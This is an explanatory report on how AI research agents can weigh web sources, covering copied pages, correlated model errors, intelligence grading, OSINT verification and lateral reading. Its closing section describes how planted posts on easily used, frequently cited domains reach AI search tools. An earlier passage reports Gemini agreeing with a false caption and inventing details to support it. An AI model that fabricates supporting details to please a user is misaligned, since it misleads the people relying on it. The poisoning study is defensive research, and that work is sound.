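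*Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors link each claim to the specific data or methods that support it. Few web pages offer anything similar, so an agent usually has to find the supporting passage itself.

An agent also can't rely on publishers to have corrected fabricated references. At the time of the medical audit, publishers had taken no action in 98.4% of cases, so a fabricated reference will usually still be in the published paper, with no warning that it is fake.

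## When do several pages count as one source?

A second page that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Copies usually don't meet this condition, and pages can fall short of it even if their writers never saw each other's work. An agent therefore has to estimate how many separate chances there were to get the claim right, which may be far fewer than the number of pages.

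### Five pages that agree

Two pages are *independent sources* for a claim if their errors are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed. For pages A and B, this means:

P(A and B both assert it | true) = P(A asserts it | true) × P(B asserts it | true)

The same must hold if the claim is false. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Independent sources may still agree most of the time. The philosopher Zach Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

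Suppose an agent picks five review sites and finds that all five give a vacuum cleaner's battery life as 60 minutes. Each site would give this figure with probability 0.8 if it were correct and 0.2 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 4. The agent's prior odds that the figure is correct are 1 to 9.

If the sites are independent, the agent can multiply their probabilities. The probability that all five assert the claim is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, if it is true, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1,024, which gives posterior odds of 1,024 to 9, or about a 99% chance that the claim is true.

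If four of the sites copied the fifth, there was only one chance to get the figure right, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The claim then has a 31% chance of being true, the same as after reading a single page. If the five pages trace back to two independent sources, the ratio is 4², or 16, and the chance is 64%.

Usually the agent doesn't know whether the sites copied. Let q be the chance that all five pages rest on one root, and assume that they are otherwise independent. The agent should average the probabilities for the two cases before dividing:

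joint ratio = (q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.8⁵) / (q × 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0.2⁵)

With q at 30%, this is (0.24 + 0.229)/(0.06 + 0.0002), or about 7.8. Other values of q give:

| Chance that all five copy one root | Joint likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99% |
| 5% | 34 | 79% |
| 30% | 7.8 | 46% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

A 5% chance that all five sites copied a single source removes most of the value of their agreement. Five independent sites would almost never all assert the same false claim, but a single source would assert it one time in five. If the claim is false and all five sites assert it, there is a 97% chance that they copied.

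Finding more pages doesn't solve this. With a 5% chance of copying, four unanimous sites give a ratio of 37, five give 34 and ten give only 14. Even if the figure were true, ten independent sites would all report it only 11% of the time, so their agreement starts to suggest copying. The agent would gain more by tracing where the five sites got their figure. If that cut the chance of copying from 5% to 1%, the ratio would rise to about 143 and the chance that the claim is true to 94%.

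### An effective number of sources

Statisticians have a shortcut for counting sources with related errors, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit to Leslie Kish's work from 1965:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If each estimate's error has variance v, the error of the average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. The effective number of sources is the value of m that makes these two variances equal.

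If r is 0.5, ten pages count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent pages. Adding more pages would never bring the effective number above 2, because it approaches 1/r as n grows.

The formula suits an agent averaging a dozen published estimates of battery life, but it can badly mislead one judging whether a claim is true. In the five-site example, a 5% chance of a common root gives a correlation of exactly 0.05, so the formula counts the five sites as 4.2 independent ones. That many independent sites would have a joint ratio above 300, but the true ratio is 34, equivalent to only about 2.5 independent sites. The average correlation, though small, comes entirely from the rare cases in which all five sites fail together.

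*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a similar warning about language models that judge other models' answers. The effective number of judges doesn't predict how often their majority vote will be right. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

### Do followers add anything?

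Philosophers have argued about the same problem with people in place of pages. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one whom more experts support. One of his counterexamples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, the ratio for their shared belief is the ratio for X's belief alone multiplied by:

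P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so this factor is 1/1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even though the follower, who has all the same opinions, is exactly as reliable as the guru. If a follower adopts only 40% of the guru's beliefs but is equally likely to adopt true and false ones, the factor is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls either kind of follower a "non-discriminating reflector" of the guru. Likewise, a website that republishes a random selection of another site's articles adds no evidence for their claims.

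Y does add evidence if Y had some chance of catching X's mistakes. Suppose an editor at a second review site reads the first site's battery figure and tests it. She republishes every true figure but catches and drops half of the false ones. Her republishing the figure then multiplies the joint ratio by 1/0.5, or 2, raising it from 4 to 8 and the chance that the claim is true from 31% to 47%. Goldman says Y can add evidence by reaching the belief without going through X, for instance by running a separate experiment, or by hearing X's reasons and examining them critically. He concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group, so creationists wouldn't become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary scientists.

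In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady thinks followers can be good judges of whom to follow. People who rely on a weather forecaster may be bad at predicting the weather but know her record well. Their trust is then evidence that she is reliable, even though they repeat her forecasts without checking them.

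Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that wholly dependent opinions count for nothing. Barnett explains her argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement carries some weight if he checks the answer or first makes sure that Beth is good at logic. It carries none if he copies blindly, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, so she sees no need for a separate principle that discounts dependent opinions.

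Barnett answers with an example in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chick's sex by one method, and one person uses another. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", the two verdicts deserve equal weight, because anyone who knows one of the millions' answers can predict all the rest. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. Chad's favourable view of Beth is evidence, but once an outsider knows about it, his copy of her answer adds nothing.

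On Barnett's account, the replies to Goldman are right that a follower's endorsement is evidence about the source, but that evidence can help only as much as certainty about the source would. Suppose a review site is equally likely to be good, with a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or useless, with a ratio of 0.5/0.5. The agent should use a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If enough well-informed people vouch for the site, the ratio will approach 9, but no number of followers can push it higher.

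On the web, how much copying a source counts as endorsing it depends on why the publisher copied. An editor who chooses one news agency over another because of its record gives some evidence that the agency is reliable, while a shopping site that copies whatever will fill a page gives no evidence that its source is reliable.

Coady makes a similar case for rumours, arguing that people tend to drop the implausible ones, so a rumour that has spread widely has passed many informal checks. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, objects that a group may find a rumour plausible because it fits false beliefs the group already holds. For example, the medieval accusation that Jews murdered Christian children spread among people who already hated Jews. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours have tended to be accurate, and to become more accurate as they spread. But colleagues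 have a stake in the truth, often know something about the subject and remember who has misled them before. Websites that repeat a battery figure seldom meet any of these conditions.

### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they could have disagreed in many ways. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analyse witnesses whose reliability is uncertain in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model, a reliable witness reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives an answer at random.

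Suppose two independent witnesses each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness guesses at random. If they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that they are right. If they agree on one of 100 equally likely answers, such as a two-digit code, the chance is 99%. Their agreement also raises each witness's chance of being reliable, from 50% to 60% in the yes-or-no case and to 98% in the case with 100 answers, since two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same one.

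Bovens and Hartmann also proved that no measure of how well statements fit together can always identify which set of statements is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. An agent therefore can't treat a set of pages as reliable just because they fit together.

All of this assumes that the pages are independent. Copying explains agreement on an unlikely detail just as well as reliability does, and if the detail is correct, the agent can't easily tell which is responsible. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying, because accurate knowledge can't explain why the pages agree on it.

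### How shared mistakes reveal copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into an algorithm that looks for copying while working out which facts are true. A companion paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, gives examples of false reports that spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

The method compares what two sources give for the same item, such as the authors of a book. Suppose each source gets 20% of items wrong, each item has 100 equally likely wrong values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. These were the settings Dong and colleagues used for their test on real data:

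| What two sources give for one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

Independent sources often agree on a true value because only one value is true. If each of two independent sources has a 20% chance of being wrong, and there are 100 equally likely errors, the chance that they share a false value is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.0004. If the agent starts with a 20% chance that one site copied the other, a single shared false value raises it to 99%, while ten shared true values raise it only to 61%.

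Sharing a common mistake is weaker evidence of copying than sharing a rare one. If half of all errors on an item are the same outdated figure, sharing that figure multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8. A shared oddity, such as an invented product name, is therefore better evidence than a shared popular misconception. Dong and colleagues extend their method to allow for common errors.

The difficulty is that an agent needs to know which values are false before it can spot the copiers, and it needs to know who copied before it can work out which values are false. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five database researchers work:

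| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
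| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, with a few changes, so a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The algorithm proceeds like this:

1. It estimates the chance of copying for every pair of sources, before settling on any true values. Sources 3, 4 and 5 agree so often that each pair gets 99%. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three researchers and get 87%.
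2. It counts votes for each value, discounting likely copies. The first source for a value counts as 1. Each later source counts as the chance that it didn't copy the value from those already counted. For Halevy, the three votes for Washington add up to 1.24 and the two for Google to 1.3.
3. It provisionally accepts the value with the most votes for each researcher, which for Halevy is Google.
4. It estimates the chances of copying again, using the provisional answers. Sources 1 and 2 now share only true values, so their chance falls to 18%. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share false values, so theirs stays high.
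5. It counts the votes again and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. In the second round, Google's total rises to 1.85, while Washington's stays at about 1.25.

This version gets four of the five researchers right but still chooses BEA for Carey, because the three related sources together count as 1.25 votes, while the two dissenting sources count as one each. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight. Source 1 gains influence over several rounds, and all five answers come out right.

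Dong and colleagues then tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops. For 100 of the books, they compared the resulting author lists with the names on the covers. A majority vote got 71% right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, also weighting sources by accuracy raised it to 87%, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement raised it to 89%. Weighting by accuracy without looking for copies got only 79%, partly because a widely copied source can look accurate when its copies agree with it. A majority vote among just the ten most-copied bookshops got only 58%, so an agent shouldn't assume that others copy a site because it is reliable.

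The algorithm needs many facts from each source, but an agent checking one battery figure may have only five short pages. The agent can still compare other details on those pages, such as the product's weight, the test conditions and any misspelled names.

The method is also weaker against publishers who plant one false claim among many true ones, on pages that differ slightly, because this leaves very little for the algorithm to find. In simulations with 25 honest sources, 1,000 crude copies of a bad source couldn't get a single false value accepted. But four falsifiers could get one accepted if they copied a source that was accurate about everything else and filled in some of their own values at random. Getting five false values accepted the same way took more than 700 falsifiers.

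Later methods of this kind, which computer scientists call *truth discovery*, also cover sources that are related without copying each other. *Fusing Data with Correlations*, by Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, counts programs that extract facts from web pages as sources. Two programs with similar rules can misread a page in the same way. Sources can also be negatively correlated, for instance because they specialise in different subjects. Such sources rarely agree, and when they do, their agreement can be stronger evidence than that of two independent sources.

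### Pages written by the same model

Five pages written separately by the same language model may count as one source, even though none was copied from another. The model is like the shared method in Barnett's example. If it gives the same answer every time, a reader who has seen one page can predict the other four.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how independent language models' answers are on questions that ask for rough quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model counted as about 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so 30 counted as about 1.65. The models were fairly small, though, and some of the correlation may come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

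Larger studies of multiple-choice questions also show different models making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

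The pattern holds for more recent models. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21, so those ten counted as 3.5. Adding some of these weaker judges to a group of six leading models doubled the group's effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added independence didn't make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

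A vote among models can therefore be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

Forecasting results are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Correlated errors also don't rule out good forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median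 forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but the experiment used only 31 questions and could easily have missed a modest difference.

Models don't always repeat the same mistake. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for one researcher's birthday. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined software components that models made up while writing code in the Rust programming language. Of the false module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other false items.

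The kind of question probably explains much of this variation. Models tend to converge on a tempting wrong answer, such as a popular misconception or an obvious name for a piece of software, but their guesses scatter when they have to guess an arbitrary detail, such as a birthday. So if five machine-written pages give the same unusual battery figure, say 47 minutes, the models probably didn't each make it up. Either they got it from a common source, which may be right or wrong, or one page copied another.

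These experiments mostly tested what models answer without consulting a source. When a page's author gives the model a test report, an interview or a press release to work from, the evidence in that material matters more than which model wrote the text. Five articles that one model writes about five separate battery tests can count as nearly five sources, unless the model misreads the results in the same way each time. But if five different models rewrite the manufacturer's press release, the agent has only the manufacturer's claims.

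When pages don't give their sources, the agent can treat the model's memory as a possible common source. Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance that all five review sites got their battery figure by asking the same model. The joint ratio is then about 4.7, and the claim has a 34% chance of being true, barely more than after reading one page. A page that describes its own test, including the floor type, power setting and recorded times, would lower that 70%, provided the agent has some reason to believe the test took place.

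## How do human investigators grade a source they cannot identify?

Investigators who can't identify a source usually grade the source and its claim separately, then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source. Many of them practise open-source investigation (OSINT), drawing conclusions from public material such as social media posts, satellite images and company records. A video may come from a frightened witness or a propagandist using a false name, and investigators often never find out which. Research agents are in a similar position and can copy many of their methods. But an agent usually can't telephone a witness or visit a street, and investigators developed most of these methods when convincing fakes were expensive to make.

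### A letter for the source and a number for the claim

British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty Code* during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the grades:

| Source | Content |
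|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true (unconfirmed, but fits the other information) |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true (agrees with some of the other information) |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful (possible, but there is no other information) |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable (other information contradicts it) |
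| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Suppose a new, anonymous member of a forum writes that the vacuum cleaner's battery lasted 45 minutes. The source gets an F, which a US Army manual quoted in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) requires for every source with no reporting history. The manual adds that an F doesn't necessarily mean the source can't be trusted. If a few customer reviews give similar figures but the manufacturer says 60 minutes, the claim gets a 3, and the post is graded F3. If a laboratory then measures 45 minutes in its own test, the grade becomes F1, because the claim is confirmed but the source still has no record.

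Most web pages should start at F, which an agent can easily mistake for E. The agent needs a record of what the source has got right and wrong in the past to give any other letter. Search tools don't supply this record, but a developer could have the agent keep a log from one task to the next.

NATO's instructions tell analysts to judge the letter and the number independently, but they rarely seem to. Icard describes a 1968 study of 695 grades that US Army officers gave during field exercises. The letter and number matched in 87% of the grades, as in A1 or B2, and 75% of the grades were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to provide credible information, but a grade that three-quarters of reports receive is little help in choosing between them.

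The words are ambiguous too. In one study that Icard cites, officers took "probable" to mean anything from a 10% to a 99% chance.

Researchers also disagree about which grade influences analysts more. In 1975, Samet found that the number counted about three times as much as the letter for 35 of 37 officers. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found no clear difference in 2023, when they asked 57 people how likely information with various grades was to be accurate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, including Mandel, ran experiments in 2025 with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Both groups gave the letter and number roughly equal weight when judging how accurate the information was, but generally relied more on the letter when judging how trustworthy it was. The results may differ because Samet's officers read realistic reports, while the later participants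 saw only the grades.

The 2023 experiments also suggested that people judge a report less consistently when its letter and number clash, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues asked for the same judgements twice and measured the differences with another formula. Errors were lowest for moderate mismatches such as A3, both in this experiment and when they reanalysed the 2023 data. The original scoring formula therefore probably produced the earlier result.

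If an agent lets one of the two grades influence the other, it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true and its source warrants a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance to 31%. If the agent marks the claim "probably true" because the source is good, then adjusts again for the source, it will reach 64% without any new evidence.

Samet recommended grading credibility on a single scale and treating the source's reliability as secondary. In Icard's formal version of this, the analyst first grades the content, then raises or lowers that grade according to the source. Icard has also proposed a grid that classifies content as true, false or indeterminate, and sources as honest, dishonest or imprecise. For example, an honest source with false content is spreading misinformation. The grid helps describe a case once the facts are known, but analysts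 usually grade a report because they don't yet know the facts. An agent can avoid the labels' ambiguity by recording a likelihood ratio next to each grade.

Machine-written pages mainly make grade 1 less reliable. Ten new reviews that agree with the forum post may look like confirmation, even if one model wrote them all from the post itself. An agent should award a 1 only if it can explain how the confirming source could have found out for itself.

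### Saving the evidence before judging it

Courts need to know that nobody altered digital evidence after an investigator found it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiries, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

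In the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether an item is worth collecting. They ask whether it seems relevant and plausible, whether it is likely to disappear, and whether collecting it could put anyone in danger. If a post may soon vanish, they save it before verifying it. Text takes up little storage, so an agent can save every page it might cite.

To preserve a page, an investigator saves its code, images, address and time of capture, then works from a copy so that the original stays untouched. EBU Spotlight's *The SIFT method*, a European Broadcasting Union guide for journalists, advises them to calculate a hash as soon as they download a document. They should also log the time, action, address and result of every step. An agent can do all this automatically, and probably more reliably than a tired reporter.

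The agent's software has to save the page before the extractor strips its layout and links. The hash will then show whether the saved copy has changed. It is less useful for comparing two captures of the same live page, whose hashes can differ just because an advertisement changed.

The *chain of custody* records who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court requires this record in chronological order, along with the source's identity and the original author and recipient. A research agent's chain might run from the saved page to a subagent's note and then to a sentence in the report. If every note points to the exact passage in the saved copy, a person can find the step where a mistake was introduced.

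Verification has three parts. *Source analysis* covers who posted the item, what else they have posted and what they might gain. *Technical analysis* examines the file, including its metadata and any signs of editing. *Content analysis* compares what the item shows or says with known facts. All three work on text. For example, the forged Niger letter failed a content check because the minister whose signature it bore had left office years earlier.

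### A real strike and a doubtful video

In June 2025, Iranian state media released a video that seemed to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the Tajrish district of Tehran. Staff at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, describe the attempts to verify it in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*:

1. State media circulated the clip on June 15 as a recording of a screen playing CCTV footage, and it went viral. A recording of a screen lacks the original file's metadata, so investigators had to rely on the picture.
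2. They *geolocated* it, which means they matched the buildings in the picture to a real place. One investigator worked out the coordinates of two strikes.
3. They compared the clip with other verified footage of the attack. Several fact-checkers and forensics experts then declared it genuine.
4. WITNESS asked specialists in AI detection to examine it. They found blurring around parts of the frame, which can mean that software has painted something in. The blast also seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians in an unnatural way.
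5. The experts never settled their disagreement. The strikes and civilian deaths were well documented, but the video may or may not have been authentic.

The second and third steps confirmed that the attack happened, but not that the footage was genuine. Suppose the buildings in a genuine clip match the real street 95% of the time, and those in a fully generated clip match 10% of the time. A match is then 9.5 times as likely with a genuine clip as with a generated one. But if someone made the fake by editing real footage of the street, its buildings would match just as often as a genuine clip's, so a match would not help tell the two apart.

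True details can make false text seem credible in the same way. A fake review can give the vacuum cleaner's correct weight, price and launch date. An agent that confirms all three has still learned very little about the battery.

Footage from several cameras is harder to fake than footage from one, because every clip has to show the same movements from a different angle. Multiple uploads of the same clip count as only one source. Bellingcat, a collective of open-source investigators, used several videos to confirm what happened when US immigration officers shot Alex Pretti in 2026, according to Prospect's *Bellingcat founder playing whack-a-mole with disinformation is always going to fail*. The equivalent in text is separate accounts from people who each saw or measured something themselves.

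Much of this work needs patience more than special software. Poynter (2026) describes journalists at the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, slowing down videos, isolating frames and analysing the sound. Poynter also quotes the investigator Henk van Ess, who says people do 60% to 70% of the work in visual forensics, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

WITNESS also tested chatbots on this kind of work in about October 2025, with poor results. ChatGPT suggested coordinates for an AI-generated video labelled as the Gaza border. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked a neutral question. But when the user said it was supposed to show the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details.

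Newer models may do better, but a developer can reduce the risk by having the agent ask a separate copy of the model where a photograph was taken, without mentioning the caption, and then compare the answer with the caption. This also works for text, where the agent can search for "How long does the battery last?" without naming a figure.

WITNESS mainly advises investigators to document every step so that others can repeat it. It also recommends that people with local knowledge lead investigations, because they notice suspicious details that outsiders miss. An agent can search in the local language and look for local reporting, but this is a poor substitute for local knowledge.

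### Leaving the page to judge it

*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar page soon after opening it to find out what others say about its publisher. *Vertical reading* means staying on the page and judging it by its appearance, references or self-description.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with PhDs, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task used the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the sites by features like fonts and footnotes, and some decided the breakaway group was more reputable. The fact-checkers left the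 sites to look up the organisations and weren't fooled.

Historians are used to scholarly publishing, where editors and reviewers check references. Footnotes are a reasonable sign of quality there, but anyone can add them to a website.

Fact-checkers also practised *click restraint*, reading through the search results before choosing one. Historians and students who did leave a page often clicked on the top result or forgot to put quotation marks around an exact phrase (Stanford News, 2017).

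Digital Promise, an education organisation, describes the fact-checkers in the study as slower to reach their conclusions, but Wineburg and McGrew's own abstract reports that they reached better-supported conclusions "in a fraction of the time". The accounts probably differ because the fact-checkers spent longer on the search results and much less time reading pages. An agent that relied on Digital Promise's summary would have reported the opposite of the original finding.

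With only 45 participants, the study can't show how large the difference is among historians or students in general. It also mostly tested people on unfamiliar websites. McGrew later found in *Internet or Archive?* that historians as well as fact-checkers used efficient approaches on a contentious historical question.

Students can learn lateral reading. In a study of 499 high school students in a US school district, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons. Students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content than a matched group who did not. The researchers didn't assign students to the lessons at random, so other differences between the classes could explain part of the gain.

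An agent can copy the basic technique by searching for a site's address while excluding the site's own pages, as SJSU Library's *Fake News* recommends. It can also read the whole list of results before opening any. It can reliably use quotation marks in its searches, though some search tools ignore them.

Lateral reading works because publishers control their own sites more than they control what others write about them. Language models have narrowed that gap, because the owner of a new site can generate 50 pages that praise it, and careless writers may add real links, as more than 330 sites did for StateGlobe's invented statistics. An agent should therefore give more weight to outside pages that the owner couldn't easily have written or influenced, such as court records, company registers and reporting from before the site had anything to sell. If nobody has written about a site, its grade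 stays at F, because the same is true of many honest small sites.

### SIFT and the mail carrier

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to evaluate online information, built lateral reading into a method called SIFT. His *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* lists four moves: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media back to their original context. According to Check Please's *SIFT*, he designed the method to replace long checklists such as the CRAAP test, which he thought derived from criteria for choosing library books.

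EBU Spotlight gives the example of a leaked study from an unknown think tank, which finds that a chemical in a local river is harmless. Using SIFT, a journalist would:

- stop before sharing or citing the study;
- find out who funds the think tank, without relying on its "About" page;
- look for other reporting on the chemical;
- find the complete study and any data behind it.

Caulfield now thinks that people should usually start with the claim instead of the source. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he argues that claims on social media rarely originate with the account that shares them. For three days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, his team counted views of Twitter posts about the attack. The six most-followed news organisations with their own websites received 112 million views, while seven accounts that existed only on Twitter received 1.6 billion. Almost all of those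 seven shared information without giving a source.

He compares investigating such an account to questioning a mail carrier about what a leaflet says. The carrier only delivered the leaflet, so the reader should go straight to checking its claims.

This advice suits a research agent when the page offers evidence of its own, so the agent should check for that first. If a site reports its own battery test, the agent needs to know who ran the test and whether they could have made it up. The agent would waste time looking into the owners of a shopping site that only repeats the manufacturer's battery figure.

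Caulfield has also drafted a version of SIFT for people who use chatbots. The user puts the claim into the chatbot, asks about the evidence, requests better sources, and opens those sources to check that the chatbot has described them accurately. He hasn't yet tested this version in a classroom. An agent can apply the last step to its own finished report by reopening each cited page and looking for the passage that supports each sentence.

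Practice seems to matter more than knowing what SIFT stands for. Caulfield says the best courses he has seen involved about seven hours of teaching, while two 45-minute sessions had a smaller effect. He criticises researchers who show people a SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes and expect a result. Language models don't learn the way students do, but a developer who adds "use SIFT" to an agent's prompt should still check whether it changes what the agent does.

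EBU Spotlight calls a finding "verified" only if it is supported by technical evidence such as a domain record, by what outsiders say, and by the original context. The guide gives no error rate for this rule of thumb. But three kinds of evidence are usually better than three similar pages, because a single trick is less likely to corrupt them all. Easily produced machine text mostly affects what outsiders say and has much less effect on a domain registry.

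### Finding where a claim first appeared

Suppose a dozen pages say that the vacuum cleaner's battery lasts 47 minutes. An agent can trace the figure like this:

1. It picks a detail that two writers would be unlikely to produce separately, such as "47 minutes on thick carpet", and searches for those exact words.
2. It follows each page's links and credits backwards. Here, nine of the 12 pages link to one comparison site, which credits "user tests".
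3. It compares the wording at each step. The comparison site has "up to 47 minutes", and the later pages have dropped "up to".
4. It puts the pages in order, using archive captures where it can.
5. It looks for anything earlier and finds a forum post from two weeks before, with a photograph of a stopwatch.
6. It checks what else the forum member has posted, as Poynter advises for images and videos, to see whether the account has a history of dubious content.

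The agent now has one test by an anonymous person and at least nine pages that add nothing to it. It should cite the forum post, restore the words "up to", and keep looking for the source of the other three pages.

The earliest copy that an agent finds may not be the original, which could be in a deleted post, a private group or a video that no search engine has transcribed. Machine rewriting makes the search harder because it changes the wording, so numbers, names and mistakes are often better search terms than phrases. EBU Spotlight suggests using AI to group a hundred or more articles by similarity when looking for the origin of a rumour. Grouping can show which pages are related, but the agent still needs dates or links to work out who copied whom.

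A human investigator who found the forum post could ask its author for the original photograph, or borrow the vacuum cleaner and time it. Sometimes only a check like this will settle the matter. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) warns that some videos are almost impossible to verify without the original file from the source. The quickest way to check a claim about an organisation may be to ask the organisation, as with KPMG's case studies. A research agent that can't contact anyone should leave the grade at F3 and tell the user whom to ask and what to ask for.

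## Do planted pages reach AI search tools on the live web?

Planted pages reach AI search tools, sometimes within a day, but mostly on subjects that almost nobody else has written about. The live tests mainly used chatbots and consumer search tools rather than research agents, but agents depend on similar search results, so the same pages probably reach them too. Experiments in sealed environments can show how a model treats a false page it is given, but not whether a search tool would have found that page.

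### Popular sources that almost anyone can post on

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI search tools 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions in March 2026. Four of the tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve English-speaking users, and six (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) mainly serve Chinese users. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

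The tools cited some sites repeatedly. The 20 most-cited domains supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's, with the other tools in between. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited domains.

The team then tried to register accounts and publish harmless test posts on 22 platforms behind frequently or widely cited domains. The barriers to both steps were low or medium on 15 of the platforms, and 18 platforms reviewed posts within minutes or without any visible delay. Some popular sources were harder to use. Reddit, the top source for both Google AI and Grok, restricts new accounts, and its communities are strict about deleting posts.

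An agent that recognises one of these domains knows where a page is, but very little about who wrote it.

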